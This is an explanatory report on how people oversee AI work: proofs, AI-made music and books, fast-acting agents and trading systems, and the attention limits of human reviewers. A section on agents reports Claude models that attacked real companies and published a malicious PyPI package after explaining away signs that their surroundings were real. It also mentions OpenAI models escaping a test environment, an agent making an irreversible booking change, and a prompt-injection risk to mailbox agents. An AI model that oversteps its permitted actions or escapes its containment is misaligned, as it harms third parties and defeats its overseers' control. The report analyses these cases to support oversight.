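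Mathematicians also have practical reasons to want a proof they can understand. Claude itself described the Fermat proof as "not readable as mathematics". About two in five of the theorem statements in its files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and an update to Lean forced changes in 26% of the main proof files. Mathlib won't accept the proof as it stands. Its rules require contributors to understand everything an AI has written for them, and more than 2,600 proposed changes are already open.

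Which view is right depends on what someone wants to do. An engineer or mathematician who only needs to rely on a theorem can do so if the statement is right and several independent checkers have accepted the proof. Someone who has to decide whether the statement is right needs to understand the definitions. Only people who want to extend the argument, or recognise when the same idea would work elsewhere, need to understand the proof.

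So far, mathematicians have had human explanations of the longest proofs. Wiles explained why Fermat's Last Theorem is true three decades before Claude's agents formalised it, and specialists in group theory wrote the 15,000 pages of their proof themselves. If an AI system proves a new theorem in 13 million lines, mathematicians will be able to establish that it is true, but they will have no human explanation of why.

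## Art, music and writing: checking work that has no right answer

Nobody can prove that a song is good the way mathematicians prove a theorem, because listeners disagree and no fact would settle the matter. A streaming service or publisher therefore can't sort AI-made work into correct and incorrect. Human oversight of such work means deciding whether to publish, recommend, pay for and label it.

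Some of these decisions depend on who or what made the work. That question does have a right answer, but it can be hard to find, and often the answer is both a person and a machine, as when a person writes a melody and software sings it.

### Deezer's 90,000 tracks a day

The French streaming service Deezer publishes unusually detailed figures on AI music. It was receiving over 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in November 2025 (Deezer, 2025) and around 60,000 in January 2026 (Reuters, *Deezer licenses AI music detection tool to French royalty agency Sacem*, 2026). *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), written for the company, reports that the number was nearly 90,000 in October 2026, more than half of all new music on peak days.

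Listening to all the AI-generated tracks uploaded to Deezer in one day would take 4,500 hours if each track lasted three minutes. That is a day's work for more than 560 people. These tracks account for only 1–3% of Deezer's streams.

Many of those streams don't come from real listeners. Deezer pays rights holders from a shared pool, so an uploader can earn money by having bots play tracks that nobody wants to hear. AI presumably makes this easier because uploaders can spread the plays across so many tracks that none gets a suspicious number. Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. If that share still held in October 2026, genuine listening to these tracks would be as little as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. Deezer excludes the streams it detects as manipulated from royalty payments. It can do this without judging the music because it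 looks at how the tracks were played.

Deezer also runs every upload through detection software. If the software classifies a track as fully AI-generated, Deezer labels it and keeps it out of automatic recommendations and editors' playlists. Deezer did this to more than 42 million tracks between January 2025 and August 2026. Anyone can still search for these tracks and play them, but Deezer plans to add a switch before the end of 2026 that will hide them from search. It has not removed them or stopped paying for genuine plays, and it says such steps would need careful consideration.

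Labels matter because people are bad at recognising AI music by ear. In a survey that Deezer commissioned in 2025, 97% of participants failed a blind test with two AI songs and one human-made song. If passing meant classifying all three correctly, random guessing would have produced a failure rate of 87.5%, so participants did worse than chance. The AI songs in the test must therefore have sounded convincingly human, and different songs could give a different result.

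*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) covered 9,000 people in eight countries and found that 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. But of more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% brought at least one fully AI-generated track with them. The two groups differ, and one track in a large library is easy to overlook, but many people have evidently saved AI music without knowing it. Whether that harmed them depends on what they care about. Someone who enjoyed the song has lost nothing as a listener, though she may have wanted her money to go to a musician. In the same survey, 80% wanted labels on both fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music.

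### How the detection software works

Music generators usually work with a compressed form of sound and then rebuild a full audio signal from it. The rebuilding leaves faint, regular traces that people can't hear. Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025), in *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, describe how they trained software at Deezer to find these traces.

To train a program to tell AI songs from human-made ones, researchers took 25,000 human-made tracks and ran each one through the compressing and rebuilding stages of several music generators. Each rebuilt copy had the same tune, performers and file quality as its original, so the two differed only in the traces the generator left. If the researchers had used unrelated songs, and the human-made ones were mostly classical and the AI ones mostly pop, the program might only have learned to recognise classical music. The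 trained program classified snippets of less than a second with 99.8% accuracy.

The detector failed when Afchar and colleagues altered the audio. Shifting the pitch by up to two semitones, which anyone can do with free software, reduced its detection rate to between 1% and 3% for most of the rebuilt versions, though it still recognised 99.4% of the human-made originals. The program seems to detect only the traces it was trained on and to classify everything else as human, which also explains why a version trained on one family of generators detected almost nothing from another. Retraining it on altered audio restored its accuracy, but the researchers expect new alterations and new generators to keep appearing, and they compare the upkeep to that of antivirus software.

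Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026), in *MUSEBENCH*, tested 11 detectors on a collection of 361,000 tracks. One of them, a later method published by Deezer's researchers, looks for regularly spaced peaks in a track's frequencies. Deezer has used it in its own detector, but the live system may differ from the published version. The table compares the published version with AST, a neural network that analyses an image-like representation of the sound.

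| Kind of error | Deezer's published method | AST |
|---|---|---|
| Human-made tracks from an unfamiliar collection, flagged as AI | 5.6% | 20.2% |
| AI tracks missed after conversion to MP3 | 12.3% | 24.9% |
| AI tracks missed after a change of pitch or timing | 93.6% | 4.2% |
| AI remixes of human-made tracks, missed | 36.8% | 4.8% |

AST catches far more altered tracks but wrongly flags more human-made ones. Another detector missed none of the remixes but flagged over 40% of the unfamiliar human-made tracks. It is debatable whether missing a remix is an error, because Deezer's label is for fully AI-generated music and these remixes began as human compositions.

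In *Detect AI music*, a page for business customers, Deezer advertises a false positive rate below 0.01%. At that rate, fewer than 6 of every 60,000 human-made tracks would get the wrong label. At the 5.6% rate that Liu and colleagues measured for the published method, 3,360 would. A wrongly labelled musician loses recommendations, so it matters which rate is closer to the truth for music unlike anything in the training data.

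AI-music detectors do worst when the music is in the background. López-Ayala, Garcia de la Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI-generated music detection in real-world broadcast monitoring*, tested their detector using a score that is 1 when it finds every AI track and raises no false alarms. It scored 0.992 on clean recordings but 0.186 on real television audio, where people often talk over the music. Training on simulated broadcasts raised the television score only to 0.472.

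### Watermarks and signed records

Instead of looking for accidental traces, a developer can add deliberate ones. A well-known method for text, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues described in 2023, works as the model writes:

1. Before each token, the software uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary at random into two halves, "green" and "red".
2. It makes the green tokens slightly more likely, so the model picks them more often when several words would do.
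3. Someone with the key later repeats the division for each token and counts the green ones.

Unmarked writing should contain about half green tokens, with a typical variation of √*T* / 2 in a text of *T* tokens. A passage of 200 tokens should therefore have 100 green tokens, give or take about 7. A count of 140 is unlikely to be due to chance, which would produce it less than once in ten million passages. But if a person rewrites half of that passage, the count falls to about 120, which unmarked writing would reach roughly once in 350 passages. A bookseller that used 120 as its threshold for short texts would wrongly accuse many authors.

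A watermark is easier to detect in a whole novel, because it can survive in the parts nobody rewrote. Paraphrasing the whole book with another model would still remove most of the evidence. Watermarks also can't identify text from a model whose developer never added one, and people who run a downloadable model themselves can switch the watermark off. Afchar and colleagues suggest that watermarks could stop most casual users from passing off AI music as human-made, but they call the technique far from flawless.

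Signed records let makers prove where a file came from. The main standard is C2PA, which camera makers and software companies support. A camera or editing program writes a record of how it made or changed a picture and computes a short fingerprint of the file. It then signs both with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the corresponding public key. If someone alters the picture afterwards, the file no longer matches the fingerprint.

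But people can remove the record. A screenshot doesn't include it, and some websites strip it from uploads, so a missing record doesn't show that a picture is fake. A valid record shows who vouches for the file, but a photographer could still use a signing camera to photograph an AI-generated image on a screen. Signed records are most useful to honest makers who want others to believe them. They would do little to stop Deezer's fraudsters, who have no reason to supply them.

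### Booksellers limit uploads

Magazines faced this problem before music services did. In February 2023 the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld, which pays 12 cents a word, closed to new submissions after receiving a mass of stories written with ChatGPT (Axios, *Science fiction mag swamped by AI-penned stories*, 2023). Its editor, Neil Clarke, said that 38% of that month's submissions were spam and led to bans (cited by Willison in *A Concerning Trend*). Clarke considered AI detectors unreliable and thought a submission fee would shut out too many genuine writers.

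Amazon, which dominates the sale of e-books, limits how much each author can upload. In 2023 it capped new self-published titles at three a day, according to Publishers Weekly's *KDP Will Limit Daily Number of New Titles*. Holloway (2026), in *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit*, reports that it introduced a limit of ten titles in 2025 and has allowed only two per format per week since 21 September 2026. An author can still publish about a hundred e-books a year.

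The limit would affect someone like the author known as Coral Hart, who reportedly released more than 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in one year. It also affects a human novelist who wants to republish a large back catalogue. Like the caps on research papers, it reduces the number of items that need checking without anyone having to identify which ones AI wrote. But it works only if Amazon can tell when several accounts belong to one person.

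The bookseller Kobo relies more on rejection. In 2025 it turned down 45% of the books that people submitted to its self-publishing service, or hundreds of thousands of titles, mostly because they appeared to be AI-generated (Lopes, 2026, *Kobo rejeita centenas de milhares de livros*). Kobo concluded that one unknown "publisher", which had sent about a thousand books, was really three language models. Kobo's chief executive, Michael Tamblyn, doesn't want to ban every book that involved AI, since authors also use it to organise research or correct their prose, so Kobo has to distinguish this kind of help from mass production.

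Traditional publishers receive fewer books but have no better test for AI writing. McGrath (2026) reports in *Publishers rely on trust, not tech, to ensure books aren't AI-generated* that some Canadian publishers ask authors to be honest about AI because they don't trust the detection tools. In March 2026 Hachette withdrew the horror novel *Shy Girl* after allegations that its author, Mia Ballard, had used AI to write it. Rogelberg (2026) notes in *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’* that Ballard denied this.

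Buyers usually know even less. Amazon requires authors to tell it about AI-generated text, but doesn't pass the information on to customers.

### What the extra books are worth

These tools also let people make things they couldn't make before. Someone who plays no instrument can describe a song and hear it a minute later, and someone who struggles to write can finish a novel without paying a ghostwriter. Much of this work doesn't need anyone's approval, because people make it for themselves or their friends.

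The economists Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) asked whether readers gain from the books that do reach the market in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*. Monthly e-book releases on Amazon rose from about 120,000 in late 2022 to around 300,000 by late 2025, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*. Reimers and Waldfogel sampled more than 330,000 titles and ran detection software on over 50,000 of them. Books with detected AI text had fewer ratings and lower star scores, and most had hardly any readers. But so many new titles were released that the number of moderately popular books still rose.

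The economists estimated that AI books raised consumer surplus, the value readers get beyond what they pay, by about 7% in 2025. That is a small gain from a near tripling of output, and a retitled version of the paper, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026), calls it modest. The economists also found that inexperienced and less popular authors were more likely to use AI. When they compared books by the same author, just over a third of the gap in readership remained.

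In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied writers' earnings by running the full text of 14,419 self-published novels through an AI detector and matching the books to daily sales. In 20% of the novels, the detector attributed more than a quarter of the text to AI. These books made up 12.1% of sales over the launch period, but their share of all sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by mid-2026. None of the novels came with a disclosure of whether AI had helped to write them.

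Average revenue from a novel's pre-orders and first 90 days on sale fell between 2023 and 2025 in six of eight genres. Among books with no detected AI text, it fell in seven of eight. The exception was the fantasy and horror group, where AI came into use last and was used least, though other changes in the market could have contributed to the declines elsewhere. Across all novels selling each quarter, revenue per book fell by more than half, as the number of novels grew 19.2-fold and revenue grew 8.9-fold. This figure exaggerates the decline because the sample begins with books from 2023 and its later quarters contain many older titles, which usually sell less.

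The two studies don't conflict, because readers can gain slightly from a wider choice while writers earn less per book. Reimers and Waldfogel found that established authors were publishing more than before, but that doesn't show they were earning more. Both studies also depend on AI detectors. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cautions that the accuracy of these detectors varies sharply with how someone produced the text.

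### Does AI help make work more alike?

Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published the best-known experiment on this question in 2024. They asked about 300 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some worked unaided, some could get one story idea from GPT-4, and the rest could get up to five. Another 600 people rated the results. Stories by writers who could get up to five ideas scored about 8% higher than unaided ones for novelty and 9% higher for usefulness, which included whether a publisher could develop the story. The least creative writers gained most. But the stories written with AI ideas were more similar to each other than the unaided stories were.

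The effect may depend on the model. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He had people write argumentative essays alone, with the original GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version trained on human feedback. Only InstructGPT made the essays significantly more alike. The sentences people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before, so the sameness came from the model's contributions. Reimers and Waldfogel describe the early findings on novelty and diversity as mixed.

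A 2025 meta-analysis by Niklas Holzner, Sebastian Maier and Stefan Feuerriegel pooled 28 studies of AI and creativity with 8,214 participants. People who worked with AI did 0.27 standard deviations better on creative tasks than people who worked without it, but their ideas were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse. Most such experiments use short tasks and give everyone the same model, so they may overstate the effects on novelists who spend a year on a book and choose their own tools.

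An editor who reads one of these stories may have good reason to accept it, since it is better than the writer would have managed alone. She could notice how alike the stories are only by comparing many of them, including those sent to other magazines. A bookseller with a whole catalogue could look for such similarities more easily. Chakrabarty and colleagues searched successful novels for rare expressions, defined as phrases found in at most five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the internet. Best-selling books with substantial AI text contained more of these borrowed phrases than those with none, and among the AI books, those with more of them earned more. The study measured how much the books resembled older books rather than each other, but a reader judging a single manuscript would be unlikely to notice either kind of resemblance.

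## Actions that are over before a person can intervene

An overseer with only one action to check may still be too late to prevent harm. A faulty trading program can lose millions in a minute, and a company that has sent its customers' data to a stranger can't get it back, whereas a publisher can withdraw a novel weeks after it comes out. The problem in the first two cases is latency, the time one item waits for a verdict, rather than throughput, the amount people check per day.

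Four delays separate a harmful action from the moment a person stops it:

reaction time = time to detect + time to understand + time to decide + time to intervene

If the harm becomes irreversible before a person can react, the action is out of human control. Hiring more people shortens a queue but does little to shorten the reaction time, since ten people who read the same alarm don't understand it ten times as fast. Where damage builds up steadily, the loss is the damage per minute multiplied by the reaction time in minutes.

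The best-documented cases come from financial markets, where programs were trading faster than people could follow long before AI agents existed.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a mistake in updating its software. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what happened. A technician had copied new code to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that turned that function on. The old function no longer detected when a customer's order had been filled, so it kept trading. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and would have to buy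 back $3.15 billion of shares it had sold in 74 others.

Things went wrong at all four stages:

| Stage | What happened at Knight |
|---|---|
| Detect | From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the old function. Staff didn't usually read such messages, and nobody acted before the market opened at 9:30. |
| Understand | Senior staff saw large positions building up at the opening, but the account mixed trades from several sources. The monitoring tool also ran late and didn't display the account's limit. |
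| Decide | Knight had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. |
| Intervene | Staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which set off the old function there too. |

The SEC doesn't say how long each stage took. Suppose a better-prepared team had needed one minute to notice the problem, five to understand it, two to decide and one to disconnect. If the losses built up at a steady rate, those nine minutes would have cost about $92 million, a fifth of the actual total.

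Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account. At that morning's average pace, the trades would have passed it in less than a second, so only software could have enforced it. But Knight hadn't connected the limit to the program that sent the orders, even though one of its trading groups already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies.

### The flash crash and a five-second pause

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within about 20 minutes. Regulators traced the crash to an investor selling 75,000 E-minis, futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010) puts the contracts' value at over $4 billion and notes that bad economic news from Europe had already made investors nervous.

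According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the investor's program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. Fast trading firms bought many of the contracts and then began selling them on. SIFMA's *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash* reports that between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. those firms traded about 140,000 contracts but reduced their holdings by only about 2,000. This trading raised the volume, which let the program sell faster. In under five minutes the E-mini fell by about 5%, and a fund that follows the same index fell by about 6%.

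People had little chance of keeping up with the market during the flash crash of May 6, 2010. ForexLive's *CFTC-SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010) describes how New York Stock Exchange quotes for 1,665 securities ran 5 to 20 seconds late or more from 2:44 p.m. *The Flash Crash*, a set of research slides, shows that high-frequency traders were reversing direction within about four seconds that day, compared with ten on the days before. The market could therefore have changed direction before anyone relying on the late quotes saw it.

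At about 2:45 p.m. the futures exchange's software automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The futures stopped falling and then recovered. CME Group says other exchanges had no such pause and shares kept falling steeply. About 300 securities traded at prices that had dropped by 60% or more.

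CME Group has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the timing fits its account. The pause also worked without anyone knowing what had caused the crash. The regulators' staff published their findings on 30 September, nearly five months later, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

### What circuit breakers and price bands achieve

A circuit breaker halts trading when prices move too far. Under the US market-wide breaker, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close, stops for another 15 minutes at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%. The 15-minute halts don't apply from 3:25 p.m. onwards.

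Other rules cover single stocks. Soon after the flash crash, the SEC proposed pausing any stock that moved 10% within five minutes, as WatersTechnology's *NYSE Helps Chop Off Fat-Finger Mistakes* reported. The later Limit Up-Limit Down plan, which Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) outlines, uses price bands to block extreme trades before they happen. If a large company's shares have averaged $100 over the last five minutes and the band is 5%, nobody can trade them below $95 or above $105. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

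The market-wide circuit breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. The times and closing falls come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

| Date | Index reached −7% at | Change by the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12% |
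| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −5.2% |

The group, made up of exchanges and the securities industry's own regulator, with advisers from trading and investment firms, concluded that the halts calmed the market without causing harm. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* also finds that the halts helped to stabilise the market overall, though its evidence is more mixed. Just after trading resumed, prices swung more and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But trading volume rose, and investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest.

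Halts could also backfire if traders rush to sell before one begins, which is known as the magnet effect. Researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, found that in March 2020 traders tended instead to hold back just before a halt. All this evidence comes from four halts in ten days, in a market that was falling because of actual bad news. A pause gives people time to catch up with events, but on 12 and 16 March prices still closed well below their level at the halt.

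### AI agents that broke into real companies

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes tests in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Each test asked a model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt stated that the model was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the test machines were online because of a misconfiguration that neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests had noticed.

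Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and took data from the company. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. In the hour or so before PyPI's security systems removed the package, 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model broke into another company and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

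People took months to notice these incidents. The earliest dated from April, and Anthropic began looking for them on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment. Anthropic found all three by the next day and told the organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two it could reach had detected anything. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

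The main obstacle to stopping these models was slow detection, not the models' speed. Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, so someone watching live would usually have had time to step in. But nobody was watching, and the time to detect was much longer than the other three delays. The PyPI package left less time to act because other companies' machines installed it automatically. Once it was online, a person would have had less than an hour to prevent the damage.

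At first Anthropic blamed the incidents mainly on operational failure. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued the task recklessly. Anthropic also reran the internal model from points in the record, and in most of the reruns the model continued its attack. The model's original decision to stop may have been luck, so a model's own restraint is a poor substitute for an outside control.

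The models ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's public products and had instructions to attack something. Ordinary agents can also do things that nobody can undo, though usually on a smaller scale. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* describes an assistant that booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't put that person back.

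### Attackers who don't need a break

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers are using agent software designed to test companies' defences. These agents work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly, learn immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run.

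The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses that AI agents exploit. But an agent can now take minutes to find a forgotten password or access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Defenders therefore have less time to correct their mistakes, although the attacks are noisy and easy to detect for now. The NCSC believes that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. Much of that work, such as deleting old keys, happens before an attack, when reaction time doesn't matter.

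### Slowing, limiting and stopping an agent

**Rate limits** cap how many actions a system can take in a given time. If an agent may delete one file every six minutes, a person who takes half an hour to react will lose about five files. The same limit makes a legitimate job of deleting 1,000 files take more than four days. A rate limit doesn't help when a single action does the damage, as with the PyPI package. It also has to cover all copies of an agent together, since 100 copies with separate limits could delete 500 files in that half hour. The limit on the program in the flash crash failed because it was a share of trading volume, which let the program trade more as the market became busier.

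**Holding periods** delay an action's effect so that someone can cancel it. If PyPI had kept new packages unavailable for two hours while its security systems examined them, it might have caught the malicious one before anyone installed it. But urgent security fixes would also have arrived two hours late. A delay also helps only if someone uses it, and Knight's staff did not act during the almost hour and a half between the first warning e-mail and the market's opening.

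**Reversible actions** give people more time to correct mistakes. An agent can move files to a recycling bin or save an e-mail as a draft, so that a person can still undo the step. This takes storage and planning. Some actions are also meant to be final, such as erasing a customer's data at her request. Nobody can reverse a leak, and undoing a change can itself go wrong. Knight's staff made matters worse by restoring an earlier version of the software, which contained the fault.

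**Restricted permissions** don't depend on anyone reacting in time, because they make some actions impossible from the start. ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from Australia's cyber agency and its foreign partners, warns that a malicious e-mail could persuade an agent that monitors a mailbox to download harmful software. An agent that can read mail but not download anything would be safe from that attack. But an agent with few permissions can do few jobs, and people have to handle the rest. Permissions also have to work as intended. Anthropic told the models in their prompts that they had no internet access, but only a properly configured network could have kept them off it. Even a real barrier can have a flaw, and OpenAI's models got out through one that nobody had known about.

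**Automatic stops** halt a system when a measurement crosses a threshold, as circuit breakers do, or when an automated monitor flags an action. They are the only kind of stop fast enough for a case like Knight's. Someone has to choose the threshold in advance, and a low one interrupts normal work. The MWCB Working Group rejected a 5% trigger for the share market because earlier triggers had proved too low. A stop can also miss the fault. Knight capped the prices of its orders, but the cap didn't apply to the 212 orders that led to its losses. Stopping one system also leaves connected ones running, as when shares kept falling while futures trading was paused.

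**Shutdown by a person** can deal with situations that nobody foresaw when setting the thresholds. It requires someone on duty at all hours who knows when to act and has the authority to act. Shutting down a busy system costs money immediately, while the harm from leaving it on is still uncertain, so people hesitate unless they have a clear rule. A manual shutdown takes effect only after the person has reacted, and it does not undo what the system has already done. Switching off Mythos 5 after it uploaded the package would not have removed the package from PyPI.

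### When waiting is also dangerous

Most of these remedies give people more time to intervene, but a company under attack may not be able to wait. If its security agent has to wait an hour before it can block a stolen account, the attacker has an hour to use the account. An approval prompt has the same effect when the person who must answer it is asleep.

Defenders can't simply remove the delays, either. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) sets out an argument by Dave Chismon of the NCSC. An attacking program gets a clear signal when it succeeds and loses little when it fails. A defensive program often has no clear sign of success, and it acts on the live systems it is supposed to protect, so a bad repair or firewall rule can cause the outage the defender feared. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it.

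Whether to wait for that person depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. A security agent should act at once if

chance that the attack is real × damage it would do during the wait > chance of a false alarm × cost of acting by mistake

Suppose an alarm has a 5% chance of being real and an analyst needs 30 minutes to check it. On an office laptop, a real attack would do $50,000 of damage in that time, while disconnecting the laptop by mistake would cost $200. Waiting therefore costs $2,500 on average and disconnecting costs $190, so the agent should disconnect the laptop. On a hospital's records system, a real attack might do $2 million of damage, but a mistaken shutdown would cost $1 million in cancelled treatment. Waiting then costs $100,000 on average and shutting the system down costs $950,000, so the agent should call the analyst.

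The NCSC's framework for judging automated defence uses similar criteria, including how far an action reaches, how serious its effects are and whether people can reverse it. In practice, nobody knows the probabilities this precisely, and an attacker who knows the rule could repeatedly set off false alarms to make the agent disconnect laptops.

Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC is also planning a national system called Cyber Shield, in which AI agents would find weaknesses and defend against them without necessarily needing human intervention. Chismon acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to make autonomous defence safe enough to rely on. He advises organisations to start with low-risk jobs, such as having AI summarise reports of new threats for human analysts, and to keep improving their ordinary security.

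## What supervising AI does to the supervisor

Many safeguards for automated systems rely on a person who takes over when something goes wrong, such as the analyst who decides whether to shut down a hospital's records system. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation tends to leave that person badly prepared. She was a psychologist at University College London who mainly studied the operators of industrial plants.

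Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches and takes over if the automation fails. But manual skills deteriorate without use, and people have trouble recalling knowledge they seldom need. An expert who has spent years watching may handle the controls like a beginner. Takeovers also tend to happen when the plant is behaving strangely, which takes more skill than usual. Operators of manual plants used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who must act at once in an emergency can't do that. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

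Something similar can happen with coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes software that checks an agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. If the software blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent may go back to asking the user for approval. The user then has to judge requests from an agent whose actions the software has repeatedly blocked as risky, after having had little reason to follow the agent's work.

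### Lapses of attention

In Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments, volunteers watched a pointer tick round a clock face and had to report its occasional double jumps. Bainbridge concluded from these experiments that even highly motivated people can't attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't help either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

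An AI agent's activity log is much busier than Mackworth's clock, so the half-hour limit may not carry over exactly. But harmful actions are still rare among the routine ones, and the person watching has to stay alert for them.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

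Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If it came entirely from the three cases with planted errors, the doctors scored about 28 points lower on those cases. Only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger. However, no group worked without AI, so part of the gap may reflect the lack of good advice rather than harm from bad advice.

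Experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which radiologists rated mammograms after seeing an AI system's suggestion. Inexperienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so wrong suggestions still often misled them.

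### Seeing the AI's answer first

People also tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. A doctor who reads an AI's diagnosis before thinking about the case may overlook alternatives she would have considered on her own.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether it matters if doctors see an AI's analysis before or after giving their own. They gave 70 American doctors a customised version of GPT-4. The group that saw its analysis first scored 85%. The group that answered first scored 75%, then 82% after seeing the AI's analysis. The difference between 85% and 82% was not statistically significant, though the trial was too small to detect a gap of that size reliably. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

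Anchoring may still be harmful. In this trial, the AI scored close to 90% by itself, so staying near its answer usually helped. But an overseer has to catch the cases where the AI is wrong, and the trial had no planted errors to test that.

### Fatigue from repeated approvals

Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command, and a developer may have to answer hundreds of these requests a day. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that people are careless.

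Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding study and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these results to support its decision to let software handle most approvals. The software blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had none of their own work at stake, which may have made them less careful than developers usually are. Those who got through 50 requests may also have been hastier from the start.

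People did better in another experiment, though their error rate was still high. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who decided case by case approved 40% of the requests in which an agent went beyond its task.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' pull requests on open-source projects over about seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of the reviews. Over the same period, reviewers became less likely to approve changes written by people.

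Yu and colleagues think reviewers were approving out of habit. They argue that reviewers who had only come to trust the agents more would still have inspected the code as closely. But better code also needs fewer comments, and the study did not measure whether the agents' code had improved. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners did describe clicking through familiar requests and becoming less careful over time. Some said they had given up reviewing the details because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information.

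### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

In the studies so far, people may have had the skill to catch errors but not used it. AI could also weaken the skill itself, which researchers call deskilling. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this at four Polish clinics. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. The AI was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

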